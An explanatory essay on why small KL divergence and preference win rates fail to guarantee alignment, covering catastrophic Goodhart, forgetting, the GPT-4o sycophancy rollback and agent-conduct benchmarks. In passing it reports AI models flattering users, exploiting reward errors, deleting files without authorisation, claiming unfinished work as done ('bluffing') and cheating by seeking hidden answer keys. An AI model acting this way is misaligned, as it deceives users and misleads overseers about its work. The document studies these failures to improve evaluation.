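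## What a small KL divergence does not guarantee

A small KL divergence does not show that tuning has done no harm, even though the gold reward in Gao and colleagues' experiments rose at first and fell only at larger divergences. KL divergence depends only on how much probability has moved between answers, not on their content. If tuning raises the probability of one of two equally likely answers to 90%, the KL divergence is 0.37 nats whether that answer gives the right dose of a medicine or the wrong one.

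### A dangerous change and a harmless one

Suppose the reference model refuses a certain kind of dangerous request 99% of the time, and tuning lowers this to 1% without changing anything else. On such a prompt, the KL divergence is

0.99 × ln(0.99/0.01) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.99) = 4.5 nats.

If one test prompt in 100 is of this kind, the average divergence over all prompts is only 0.045 nats. If one real prompt in 10,000 is of this kind, a random sample of 500 test prompts has a 95% chance of containing none, in which case the measured divergence is zero.

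Suppose the reference model writes "do not" and "don't" equally often, and tuning makes the policy always write "don't". Each choice adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the KL divergence. If a choice like this between contractions, spellings or synonyms comes up about every 14 tokens, the divergence is about 0.05 nats per token, or 15 nats over a 300-token answer. Few readers would notice the difference, but this KL divergence is more than 300 times that of the policy that stopped refusing.

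A KL penalty applies the same formula to both changes. With a β of 0.1, it subtracts 1.5 units of reward per answer for the new style. For the loss of refusals, it subtracts 0.45 on each dangerous prompt and nothing on other prompts. The best policy under that penalty would refuse 1% of dangerous prompts instead of 99% if the reward model scored compliance only 0.92 higher than refusal.

Measuring the divergence separately on sensitive prompts would expose the lost refusals, since 4.5 nats is far from zero. They would be harder to spot if the policy had also changed its style, and the divergence were 15 nats on ordinary prompts and perhaps 19.5 on sensitive ones.

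### Comparing methods by KL

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar gain, and they concluded that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation between methods. Best-of-n only chooses among answers the reference model has already written, so doubling n adds at most 0.69 nats. Reinforcement learning starts each step from the previous step's policy, and without a KL penalty its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

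Some of that movement may be unrelated to the reward. Best-of-16 has a divergence of 1.84 nats and wins 94% of comparisons with a single answer when the reward model is used as the judge. Adding the harmless change of style raises the divergence to 16.8 nats. The win rate stays at 94% if style doesn't affect the reward model's scores, so two policies with the same reward can differ ninefold in KL. Gao and colleagues also note the opposite case, in which a very small but well-targeted change alters behaviour substantially with little KL divergence.

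### How errors in the reward can defeat a KL limit

A small KL divergence does not always limit the damage from an imperfect reward model. Kwa and colleagues show that this depends on how often the reward model makes extreme errors. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x, for example as 1/x³. Normal distributions are light-tailed.

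If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can gain as much of it as one likes at almost no KL divergence. The construction has three steps:

1. Choose a very high score t and a constant c, which sets the size of the gain.
2. Raise the total probability of all answers scoring above t to c/t, keeping their proportions to one another.
3. Scale down the probability of every other answer by a common factor.

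The boosted answers each score more than t and make up a share c/t of the output, so they add at least about c to the average reward. For large t, the KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) · ln[ (c/t) / P(U > t) ],

where P(U > t) is the reference model's probability of an answer scoring above t. As t rises, the first factor shrinks and the logarithm grows. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the product falls towards zero. With an exponential tail, the two effects cancel.

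The table gives an example with c = 10. The probability that the reference model scores above x is 1/x³ (for x of at least 1) in the heavy-tailed case and e^(−x) in the light-tailed case.

| t | Share of answers above t | Heavy tail: gain in reward | Heavy tail: KL | Light tail: gain in reward | Light tail: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 14.9 | 1.06 nats | 10.0 | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 15.0 | 0.15 | 10.0 | 9.9 |
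| 10,000 | 0.1% | 15.0 | 0.02 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15.0 | 0.0003 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

A larger c raises the gain, and a high enough t again makes the divergence negligible. In the light-tailed case, no policy can gain 10 units with a divergence below 7.6 nats.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that the average of a light-tailed quantity can't move far when the KL divergence is close to zero. So if the true value is light-tailed and the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies have an enormous proxy reward but no more true value than the reference model. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart". The proof covers language models because the reward depends only on the finished text, so one can reweight whole answers by their reward and then work out the next-token probabilities that produce the new distribution.

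Keeping only answers whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold can also fail if the proxy's errors are independent of true value and have a much heavier tail than true value does. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the accepted answers returns to that of the reference model, because an extreme score is nearly always due to an extreme error.

If errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, weakening the KL penalty raises true value without limit, provided that true value has no maximum. This result can fail without independence. In the paper's example, true value has a normal distribution with a variance of 1. Answers within one standard deviation of the average receive normal errors with a variance of 4, and all others receive none. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores still go mostly to mediocre answers, because only those answers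 can get a large boost from error. Selecting for ever higher scores therefore eventually gives no gain in true value.

The theorem proves that bad policies exist at a low KL divergence, but it doesn't show that training finds them. With the heavy tail in the table, the reference model writes an answer scoring above 10,000 once in a trillion attempts. A training run that samples a few million answers would probably never produce one to reinforce. A score above 100 occurs once in a million attempts, so the case in that row is a more realistic danger.

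Kwa and colleagues think an ordinary KL penalty will more likely let both the reward and the divergence grow, which could still raise true value. They expect worse results when a developer caps the divergence or adjusts β to hold it at a target. The policy can then raise its reward by making its rare exploits more extreme, and stay within the cap by exploiting less often or letting its ordinary answers deteriorate. Once the reward is very large, worse ordinary answers reduce it by a smaller share. Their argument rests on a simple model, not an experiment.

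A reward with a fixed maximum rules out unlimited gain, but it can misrepresent the goal when real outcomes are extreme. For example, a stock-trading agent whose rewards stop at some limit has no incentive to account for gains or losses beyond it.

### The tails of two reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy tails on two open ones, Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts generated by Llama 7B Chat, which are closer to what a policy would produce.

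The Pythia model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's texts were approximately normal, so neither showed a heavy tail. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with an outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

Random samples rarely reach the far end of a distribution, so the researchers also searched by optimisation for token sequences that Starling scored very highly. The best sequence scored 2.24, but its probability under Llama was about e^(−1340). A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. If the reward distribution were heavy-tailed, the gain would have been far larger or the divergence far smaller.

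These results are reassuring about two reward models from 2024 or earlier. The search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and a light-tailed reward suggests, but does not prove, that the errors are light-tailed. Light tails also do not prevent over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and true value are related, so the features a reward model overrates also make answers worse. They did not measure this relation in their experiments.

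### Does KL predict forgetting?

Tuning a model on one task can damage its ability at others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A language model has too many skills to test them all, so a single number that predicted forgetting would be useful. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proposes using the KL divergence between the original and tuned models, measured on prompts from the new task.

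The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task, they compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, across many training settings. They tested the language model's existing skills on six benchmarks, including MMLU and a coding test, and the robot's on opening and closing drawers. At the same accuracy on the new task, models trained with reinforcement learning retained much more of their existing skills.

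To study the cause, the researchers built a task small enough that they could train networks on it hundreds of times. A three-layer network learned to label pictures of clothes and to respond to a handwritten digit with any digit that matched it in being odd or even. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured forgetting by how much worse it became at labeling clothes. The table gives the R² of a quadratic curve that predicts forgetting from each measure.

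| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(original ‖ tuned) | 0.96 |
| KL(tuned ‖ original) | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between outputs | 0.80 |
| Change in weights, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations, two measures | 0.52 to 0.55 |

The KL direction that predicted best is the opposite of the one used in the usual RLHF penalty, though the usual direction did nearly as well. The fit was weaker for the language models (R² = 0.71), which Shenfeld and colleagues attribute to noise in estimating KL and accuracy.

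The researchers also used the small network to test whether KL divergence causes forgetting. They calculated which correct labels would require the least KL divergence from the original network, and fine-tuned it on those labels. The fine-tuned network forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. Supervised training can therefore preserve old skills well if its examples are close to what the model would already produce.

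This also suggests why reinforcement learning forgets less. Suppose a model solves a problem 25% of the time. A policy that keeps only the model's correct answers, in their original proportions, has a KL divergence from the model of ln 4, or 1.39 nats, the least possible for any policy that is always right. A policy that always recites one outside solution, which the model gave a probability of e^(−50), is also always right but has a divergence of 50 nats. Reinforcement learning reweights the model's own answers, so it tends towards the first policy. Shenfeld and colleagues prove this under conditions that neural networks don't generally meet. They say they can't explain how a larger divergence damages old skills and haven't tested the relation in the largest models.

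### Tests of the prediction in 2026

Some later work supports the relation. *TMS* (Khan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found more forgetting with methods that had a larger KL divergence on new-task prompts. Qwen 2.5 3B's score on a set of science questions fell from 80.5% to 42.7% after supervised fine-tuning, but only to 80.2% after reinforcement learning with GRPO. This comparison can't isolate the effect of KL, because the methods also differ in other ways. *GFT* (2026) already uses average KL on the training data as a stand-in for forgetting.

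Other results show that the relation between KL and forgetting can disappear or reverse. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested it on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, measuring forgetting on instruction-following and mathematics. After training on a dataset called KUP, higher KL went with more forgetting, but after training on biomedical questions the correlation was often negative. Each correlation rests on only six runs, so it must exceed 0.81 in magnitude to be statistically significant. The experiment therefore fails to confirm the law but does not refute it.

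The training method may matter as well. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found that KL divergence tracked forgetting under evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and move towards those that score well. It found no association under GRPO. GRPO's KL penalty kept the divergence from drifting steadily upwards, and a correlation is hard to detect when one quantity barely varies.

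A KL divergence logged in training may not apply to the model that people eventually use. In *CRAFT* (2026), forgetting fell as KL rose, with a rank correlation of −0.65 across 11 tasks. The method learns each task separately, then merges the update into a component shared with earlier tasks, giving less weight to updates with a larger KL. The task with the largest KL, 1.83 nats, received a weight of 0.25 and caused no forgetting. These KL values were measured before the merge, so the result does not contradict Shenfeld and colleagues.

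Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, compared three ways of training a small Qwen model on mathematics. The model kept 83% of its scores on two other benchmarks after harsh supervised fine-tuning, 95% after learning from the damaged model that this fine-tuning produced, and 99% after reinforcement learning. Yet all three methods changed its outputs by almost the same amount, between 0.0109 and 0.0110 on a measure that compares the words in sampled texts. The result casts doubt on summarising change in one number, but it does not test KL divergence, which is a different measure.

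A more basic objection is that KL divergence depends on the prompts used to measure it. Luo, Wang and colleagues argue in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) that forgetting depends on how much the model has changed on prompts from the old task. Change on the new task's prompts can be used to estimate this only if the two sets of prompts are similar enough. In the refusal example, a developer who measured KL only on mathematics problems would get zero, even though the model had lost nearly all its refusals.

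Luo and colleagues trained vision-language models on five tasks in turn, from medical questions to navigation. When trained with GRPO, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 59.3% accuracy on each task just after learning it, but 48.5% across all five at the end. Adding a KL penalty on the current task raised the final average to 52.2%. But across the three model sizes, the penalty did not consistently improve final accuracy, and it always reduced accuracy on newly learned tasks.

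Their method limits how much the weights that moved most during earlier tasks can change. With it, the 4-billion-parameter model finished at 67.3%, compared with 55.9% for the best competing reinforcement learning method, and its KL divergence on old-task prompts was lower. This fits their explanation, though restricting the weights may also help in other ways.

### Pinsker's bound

KL on the relevant prompts does give one firm guarantee. For any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of correct answers,

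|average score of the policy − average score of the reference model| ≤ √(KL/2).

The difference in average score cannot exceed the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the two models' probabilities for any set of answers. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most √(KL/2). The KL divergence must be computed in nats over whole answers, on the same prompts as the score, but either direction of the divergence works. The bound also holds for averages over many prompts.

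| KL divergence | Largest possible change in score |
|---|---|
| 0.005 nats | 5 percentage points |
| 0.02 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 50 |
| 2 | 100 |

At a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, Pinsker's inequality guarantees that a model that used to answer 80% of questions correctly still answers at least 70% correctly. At 2 nats, the bound allows a change of 100 percentage points, so it rules out nothing. For a 300-token answer, 2 nats is less than 0.007 nats per token, and many RLHF policies move much further from the original model. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality limits the change at 2 nats to 93 points, which is hardly more useful.

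Luo and colleagues derive the same bound using the average KL per token multiplied by the maximum number of tokens. Khan and colleagues prove a version with √(2 · KL), which is twice as large and no longer rules out any change once the KL reaches 0.5 nats.

The bound applies only to the average over the prompts on which the developer measured KL. In the refusal example, the overall divergence of 0.045 nats implies that the refusal rate across all prompts changed by at most 15 points, and it changed by about 1. On the dangerous prompts, where the rate changed by 98 points, the divergence is 4.5 nats, which puts the bound above 100 points, so it doesn't limit the change at all.

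A small KL divergence also does not limit the change in average reward when the reward has no maximum. In the heavy-tailed example at 0.02 nats, the average proxy reward rises by 15, while the average of any quality measure on a scale from 0 to 1 can change by at most 0.1. That limit rules out a collapse in average quality, but the policy may still be no better than the reference model.

To guarantee that a model loses no more than 5 points on an old skill, a developer would need a divergence of at most 0.005 nats on prompts that test that skill. With those prompts and a way to mark the answers, the developer could measure the loss directly.

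## Why a preferred model need not be an aligned one

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version did well in the company's evaluations, and users who tried it liked it. OpenAI withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a sycophantic model as one that single-mindedly pursues human approval. Sycophancy can therefore raise a model's win rate, which measures approval.

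### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trained GPT-4o with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users liked the answers. An update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with fresher data and changes to how the model used memory. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial when tested individually, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

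A modest change in the weights given to reward signals can make training favour flattery. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.5 lower than a frank one on the main signal and 1 higher on thumbs-up/down ratings. The flattering answer scores 0.2 lower overall when the signals are weighted 80% and 20%, but 0.1 higher when they are weighted 60% and 40%.

OpenAI had several chances to notice before the launch.

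| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| Dedicated test for sycophancy | None in the launch process |

The expert testers did not explicitly name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between their subjective impressions and the favourable measurements, and it launched the update because users had responded positively. It later called this the wrong decision.

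The A/B test was poorly suited to revealing the problem. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how much people used the model. A model that had learned to get thumbs-up ratings by agreeing with people would also get good ratings in the test.

OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and it changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about a day later. Besides flattering users, the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

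On 29 April, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A user can press thumbs-up seconds after reading an encouraging answer, but the harm from a rash decision may not appear for weeks. The company said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In a second account on 2 May, it promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, rely more on hands-on testing, and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also planned a trial phase before releases for users who want to give feedback.

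Both accounts come from OpenAI, the company responsible, and neither shows how much approval or sycophancy rose. OpenAI called its explanation of the cause an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal. The case is therefore strong evidence that a model can have a serious fault despite favourable preference data, but weaker evidence about which change caused the fault.

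A test for sycophancy has to separate agreement from accuracy. Personal advice often has no known right answer, but a tester can keep the facts fixed and change only what the user seems to want to hear. For example, the tester could submit the same business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's. If the model rates the plan 8 out of 10 in the first case and 5 in the second, the 3-point difference measures deference to the user, regardless of which answer users would prefer.

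### Failures too rare for a win rate

GPT-4o's sycophancy was common enough for users to notice within days. A rarer fault can be just as serious and barely change the win rate. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 times. Even if each of those answers turns a certain win into a certain loss, the win rate falls by only 0.1 percentage points, or about 0.7 Elo points. If the model would have won only half of those comparisons with a safe answer, the win rate falls by 0.05 points.

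A margin of error of ±1 point near a 50% win rate requires about 9,600 votes, so a margin of ±0.1 points requires 100 times as many, or about 960,000. An 80% chance of detecting a 0.1-point change requires about two million votes, even if the comparison rate is known exactly. The calculation also assumes that voters recognise every dangerous answer.

Checking answers directly for the failure takes far fewer samples than detecting it through preference votes. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 answers has a 95% chance of containing at least one failure. This is because votes between two good models vary almost as much as coin tosses, which hides a small change. A model that never gave dangerous answers would have a count of zero, so even one such answer reveals the failure.

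A targeted test improves on this by concentrating on situations in which the failure can occur. The overall failure rate is

P(failure) = P(situation) × P(failure, given the situation).

If a situation arises in one conversation in 1,000 and the model always fails in it, 3,000 ordinary conversations will contain about three examples. A tester who writes 100 prompts for that situation will see the failure on the first one. The tester can also use the prompts to distinguish a model that always fails from one that fails 60% of the time, which is hard to do with only three examples.

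Rare failures matter because so many people use these models. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If each received only one answer a week, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 500,000 failures a week.

*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) is an example of a broad targeted test. It tests 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, in categories such as honesty, manipulation and corrigibility (a model's willingness to accept correction). A language model scores the answers, and the researchers checked its scores against those of human judges. Statistical analysis found a general factor, meaning that models that do well on one behaviour tend to do well on others.

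Even this many scenarios leave only about 24 for each behaviour. If a model passes all 24 scenarios, a tester can rule out failure rates above about 12% in scenarios of that kind, but not a rate of 5%. The general factor might allow a tester to predict one behaviour from others, although 24 models are few for an analysis of 37 behaviours. A model with a high overall score could also still have a single, dangerous weakness.

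A targeted test estimates the second probability in the formula, but not how often the situation arises. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, Anthropic said it wanted to find the most concerning actions a model might attempt if given the opportunity, not how likely such opportunities were in real use. A 20% failure rate in such a test would mean one failure in five real conversations if the situation arose in every conversation, but one in five million if it arose in one conversation in a million.

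### Helpfulness against harmlessness

For some requests, the answer a user would find most helpful is also the most harmful. Bai and colleagues collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harm. In ordinary conversations, crowdworkers chose the more helpful reply. In others, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply, which the researchers treated as the one to avoid. A reward model trained mainly on one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other. Training on a mixture of both largely resolved this conflict, because a reward model can learn to favour helping with ordinary requests and refusing dangerous ones.

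A single rating may not show how a model handles each kind of request. Suppose 90% of test prompts are ordinary, 10% are dangerous, and judges prefer refusals on the dangerous ones. Two models have the following win rates against the same baseline.

| Model | Ordinary prompts | Dangerous prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 5% | 50% |
| B | 45% | 95% | 50% |

Both models get the same Elo rating as the baseline, although A usually complies with dangerous requests and B usually refuses them. If only 1% of prompts are dangerous, A's overall win rate rises to 54.5% and B's falls to 45.5%, so A leads by 63 Elo points. The mix of prompts therefore determines how much safety affects the ratings, perhaps without anyone having chosen that weight.

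Separate ratings for the two kinds of prompt would show the difference if the judges want refusals. On a public voting site, the person who makes the request also judges the answers. Someone who sincerely wants instructions for a crime will probably vote for the model that supplies them. Bai and colleagues could treat the chosen reply as the worse one because they had told crowdworkers to pick the harmful reply, but a voting site gives no such instruction.

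### When votes understate strong preferences

Pooling can also fail when nobody wants anything harmful and people simply differ in what they need. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how well a policy trained on pooled votes serves people on average. In their model, each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer, and prefers answer x to answer y with probability

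σ(s · (u(x) − u(y))),

where u is that person's utility and s is how sharply choices respond to it. (The paper's symbol for s is β, but here β is the weight of the KL penalty.) With s = 5, a person picks an answer that is better by 0.2 about 73% of the time, and one that is better by 1 about 99% of the time. The advantage is five times as large, but the vote share cannot grow in proportion because it is already close to 100%.

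Votes can split evenly between answers with very different average utility. Suppose 9.2% of people value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0. The remaining 90.8% value answer A at 0 and every other answer at 0.04. Against any other answer, A wins 99.3% of the first group's votes and 45.0% of the second group's, or 50% overall. Yet its average utility is 0.092, compared with 0.036 for each of the others.

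If each person votes only once, even an unlimited number of votes cannot show that answer *a* is the best, because voters split evenly on every pair of answers. Several votes from each person might show it, because the same people would keep choosing *a*.

Gölz and colleagues define distortion as the best average utility available within a KL budget, divided by the average utility of the policy that a training method produces, in the worst case. With one vote per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

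(s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)),

which is about 2.5 for s = 5. RLHF can do much worse than this when it has to work within a KL budget.

### Three answers and a KL budget

Gölz and colleagues prove this with an example in which a large majority and a small minority value three answers differently. The numbers here come from their construction with s = 5.

| Group | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
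|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (97%) | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Minority (3%) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.194 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

Answer *c* is best on average, and *a* is more than six times as good as *b*. People choose *a* over *b* 71% of the time. Against *c*, however, *a* wins only 3.2% of votes and *b* wins 3.6%. The majority almost always picks *c* over either answer. The minority nearly always picks *b* over *c* but is indifferent between *a* and *c*, so only half of its votes go to *a*.

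Now suppose that the training data consists mostly of comparisons with c.

| Comparisons | Expected wins for a | Expected wins for b |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 of a with c | 649 | – |
| 20,000 of b with c | – | 726 |
| 100 of a with b | 71 | 29 |
| Total | 720 | 755 |

The Bradley-Terry fit gives b a higher reward than a because b has more wins and both were compared with the same opponents equally often. The 100 direct comparisons between a and b favor a, but they are too few to change the result.

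This error would do no harm if the policy could always give c, which has by far the highest reward, but the KL limit prevents that. Suppose the reference model gives a and b half the time each and gives c once in 10³⁰⁰ answers. With a limit of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, the policy can give c at most about 0.1% of the time, but it can give either a or b almost always. RLHF trains it to give b, which has a higher reward than a. Its average utility is then about 0.03, while another policy with the same KL divergence could have reached 0.19.

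The possible loss grows exponentially with s. When s = 10, a minority of 0.02% is enough to put b ahead of a, even though a is about 500 times as good on average. For this to happen, comparisons would have to include c more than 20,000 times as often as a or b.

Nash learning from human feedback avoids this problem. It looks for a policy that does not lose, on average, to any other policy within the same KL budget. No policy within that budget can give c often, so the method effectively compares a with b and chooses a. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method always achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee from single votes. With s = 5, it gets at least 39% of the best average utility available within the budget.

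These are worst cases, and the proofs do not establish how often similar cases occur in practice. The example works only if the answers people compared differ greatly from the reference model's. Developers often ask people to compare the reference model's own answers, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do in that case. Their measure also assumes that one person's utility can be added to another's, which votes cannot confirm.

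The same reasoning applies to leaderboards, because Arena fits ratings the way RLHF fits rewards. When s is large, the top-ranked model may be about s times less useful to the average user than another model on the list. If the pairs of models are chosen unevenly enough, the difference has no limit. Gölz and colleagues were concerned that Arena showed new and highly ranked models more often, a practice it has since reduced.

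A model with high average utility for its users may still not be aligned, because its answers may harm other people. A persuasive fake job reference could greatly help the person who asked for it and harm the employer who believes it.

### Arena's Alignment Index

Some newer evaluations measure what a model does instead of which answer people prefer. On 8 October 2026, Arena introduced its Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions with real users. In these sessions the models act as agents, carrying out tasks in several steps with tools such as web search or a command line.

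The index covers several kinds of misconduct. For example, an agent may take an action the user did not authorise, such as deleting files. It may attribute a fact or statement to a source that does not contain it, or claim to have finished something it has not done, for instance by reporting checks it never performed. Arena found that alignment had improved from one generation of models to the next but that the newest still failed in these ways. It listed GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest-scoring models.

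Votes can miss failures such as false claims of completion. In an earlier analysis of agent sessions, Arena (2026) found that agents usually attempted every part of a multi-part request and, when they fell short, typically left one part incomplete. Less often, an agent presented incomplete work as complete, which Arena calls "bluffing". A user who believes the claim has no reason to complain and may press the approval button. The agent leaderboard that accompanied this analysis counts approvals and praise, so a successful bluff could improve a model's score.

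Real sessions reflect how often the opportunity to misbehave arises, which gives them an advantage over written scenarios. Comparing models on real sessions is fair only if the models receive similar tasks, which Arena's agent leaderboard achieves by assigning models to sessions at random.

There are too few sessions to measure very rare failures. An even split would give each model about 3,300. If an agent misbehaves in 5% of sessions, the margin of error is about 0.7 percentage points, small enough to distinguish it from an agent that misbehaves in 7%. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, the agent would fail about three times on average, and a count of three is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.2 to 2.6 per 1,000.

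Tests of model conduct can rank the same models differently. UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes a preliminary alignment ranking with several OpenAI models in the lead and Claude Opus 5.5 in sixth place. But IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated least on CheatBench, a test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. It cheated 11% of the time, compared with 39% for the next model, Muse Spark 1.3, and 78% for Grok.

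The two results need not conflict. CheatBench measures how often models take shortcuts such as looking for a hidden answer key, while Arena's index covers other misconduct in tasks that users chose. The Grok versions may also have differed. Instructions affect conduct too. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's developers, told IT Brew that instructing a model to do its own work can sometimes keep cheating under control. Such a score therefore describes a model's conduct on particular tasks under particular instructions.

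### Asking judges about specific conduct

A defender of preference tests can reply that the problem is the question voters are asked. Voters who choose the answer they like will reward flattery, but the same voters could instead judge which answer was more honest, or which agent followed its instructions more closely. Pairwise comparison, Elo ratings and confidence intervals would all work as before.

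*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to values. A group of language models receives a set of scenarios and a constitution, a written description of a value system. Each model responds to the scenarios and judges how well the others' responses fit the constitution. An algorithm called EigenTrust combines these judgments into one score per model, giving more weight to judges that score well. The method needs no answer key, so it suits traits on which reasonable judges disagree, but nothing outside the group can correct an error that most of the models share. If they all rate flattery as kind, a flattering model will score well under a constitution that calls for kindness.

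Arena labelled more than two million factual claims from about 170,000 comparisons and combined the labels with its ordinary preference votes in one Bradley-Terry fit, giving factuality a default weight of 25%. Arena expects this to keep inaccurate models from the top of the leaderboard, but how far it does so depends on the weight. If the method simply averaged the two ratings at the default weight, a 100-point lead in preference would make up for a 300-point deficit in factuality. Publishing the factuality rating separately would avoid offsetting one against the other.

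A comparison between models can measure their conduct only if the judges have evidence that ordinary voters rarely have. For example, judges need the log of an agent's commands to tell whether it ran the tests it says it ran, and they need to check the facts to tell whether an answer is honest. The prompts must also give the models a chance to misbehave. Comparing two recipes doesn't show whether either model would delete files without permission.

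Reading thousands of logs is slow, so evaluators will often use a language model as the judge. This reintroduces the biases of model judges, including a preference for their own answers, which Arena found they choose 70% more often than people do. Asking the judge a narrow question with a checkable answer should reduce this bias compared with asking for a general preference, and people can verify a sample of the verdicts.

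Judges must report how often each model fails, because a comparison shows only which one did worse. Suppose model A deletes files without permission in 2% of sessions and model B in 4%. If judges see one session from each and declare a tie when both or neither delete files, A wins 3.9% of comparisons, B wins 1.9%, and the rest are ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives A a win rate of 51%. A's win rate would also be 51% if it never deleted files and B did so in 2% of sessions.
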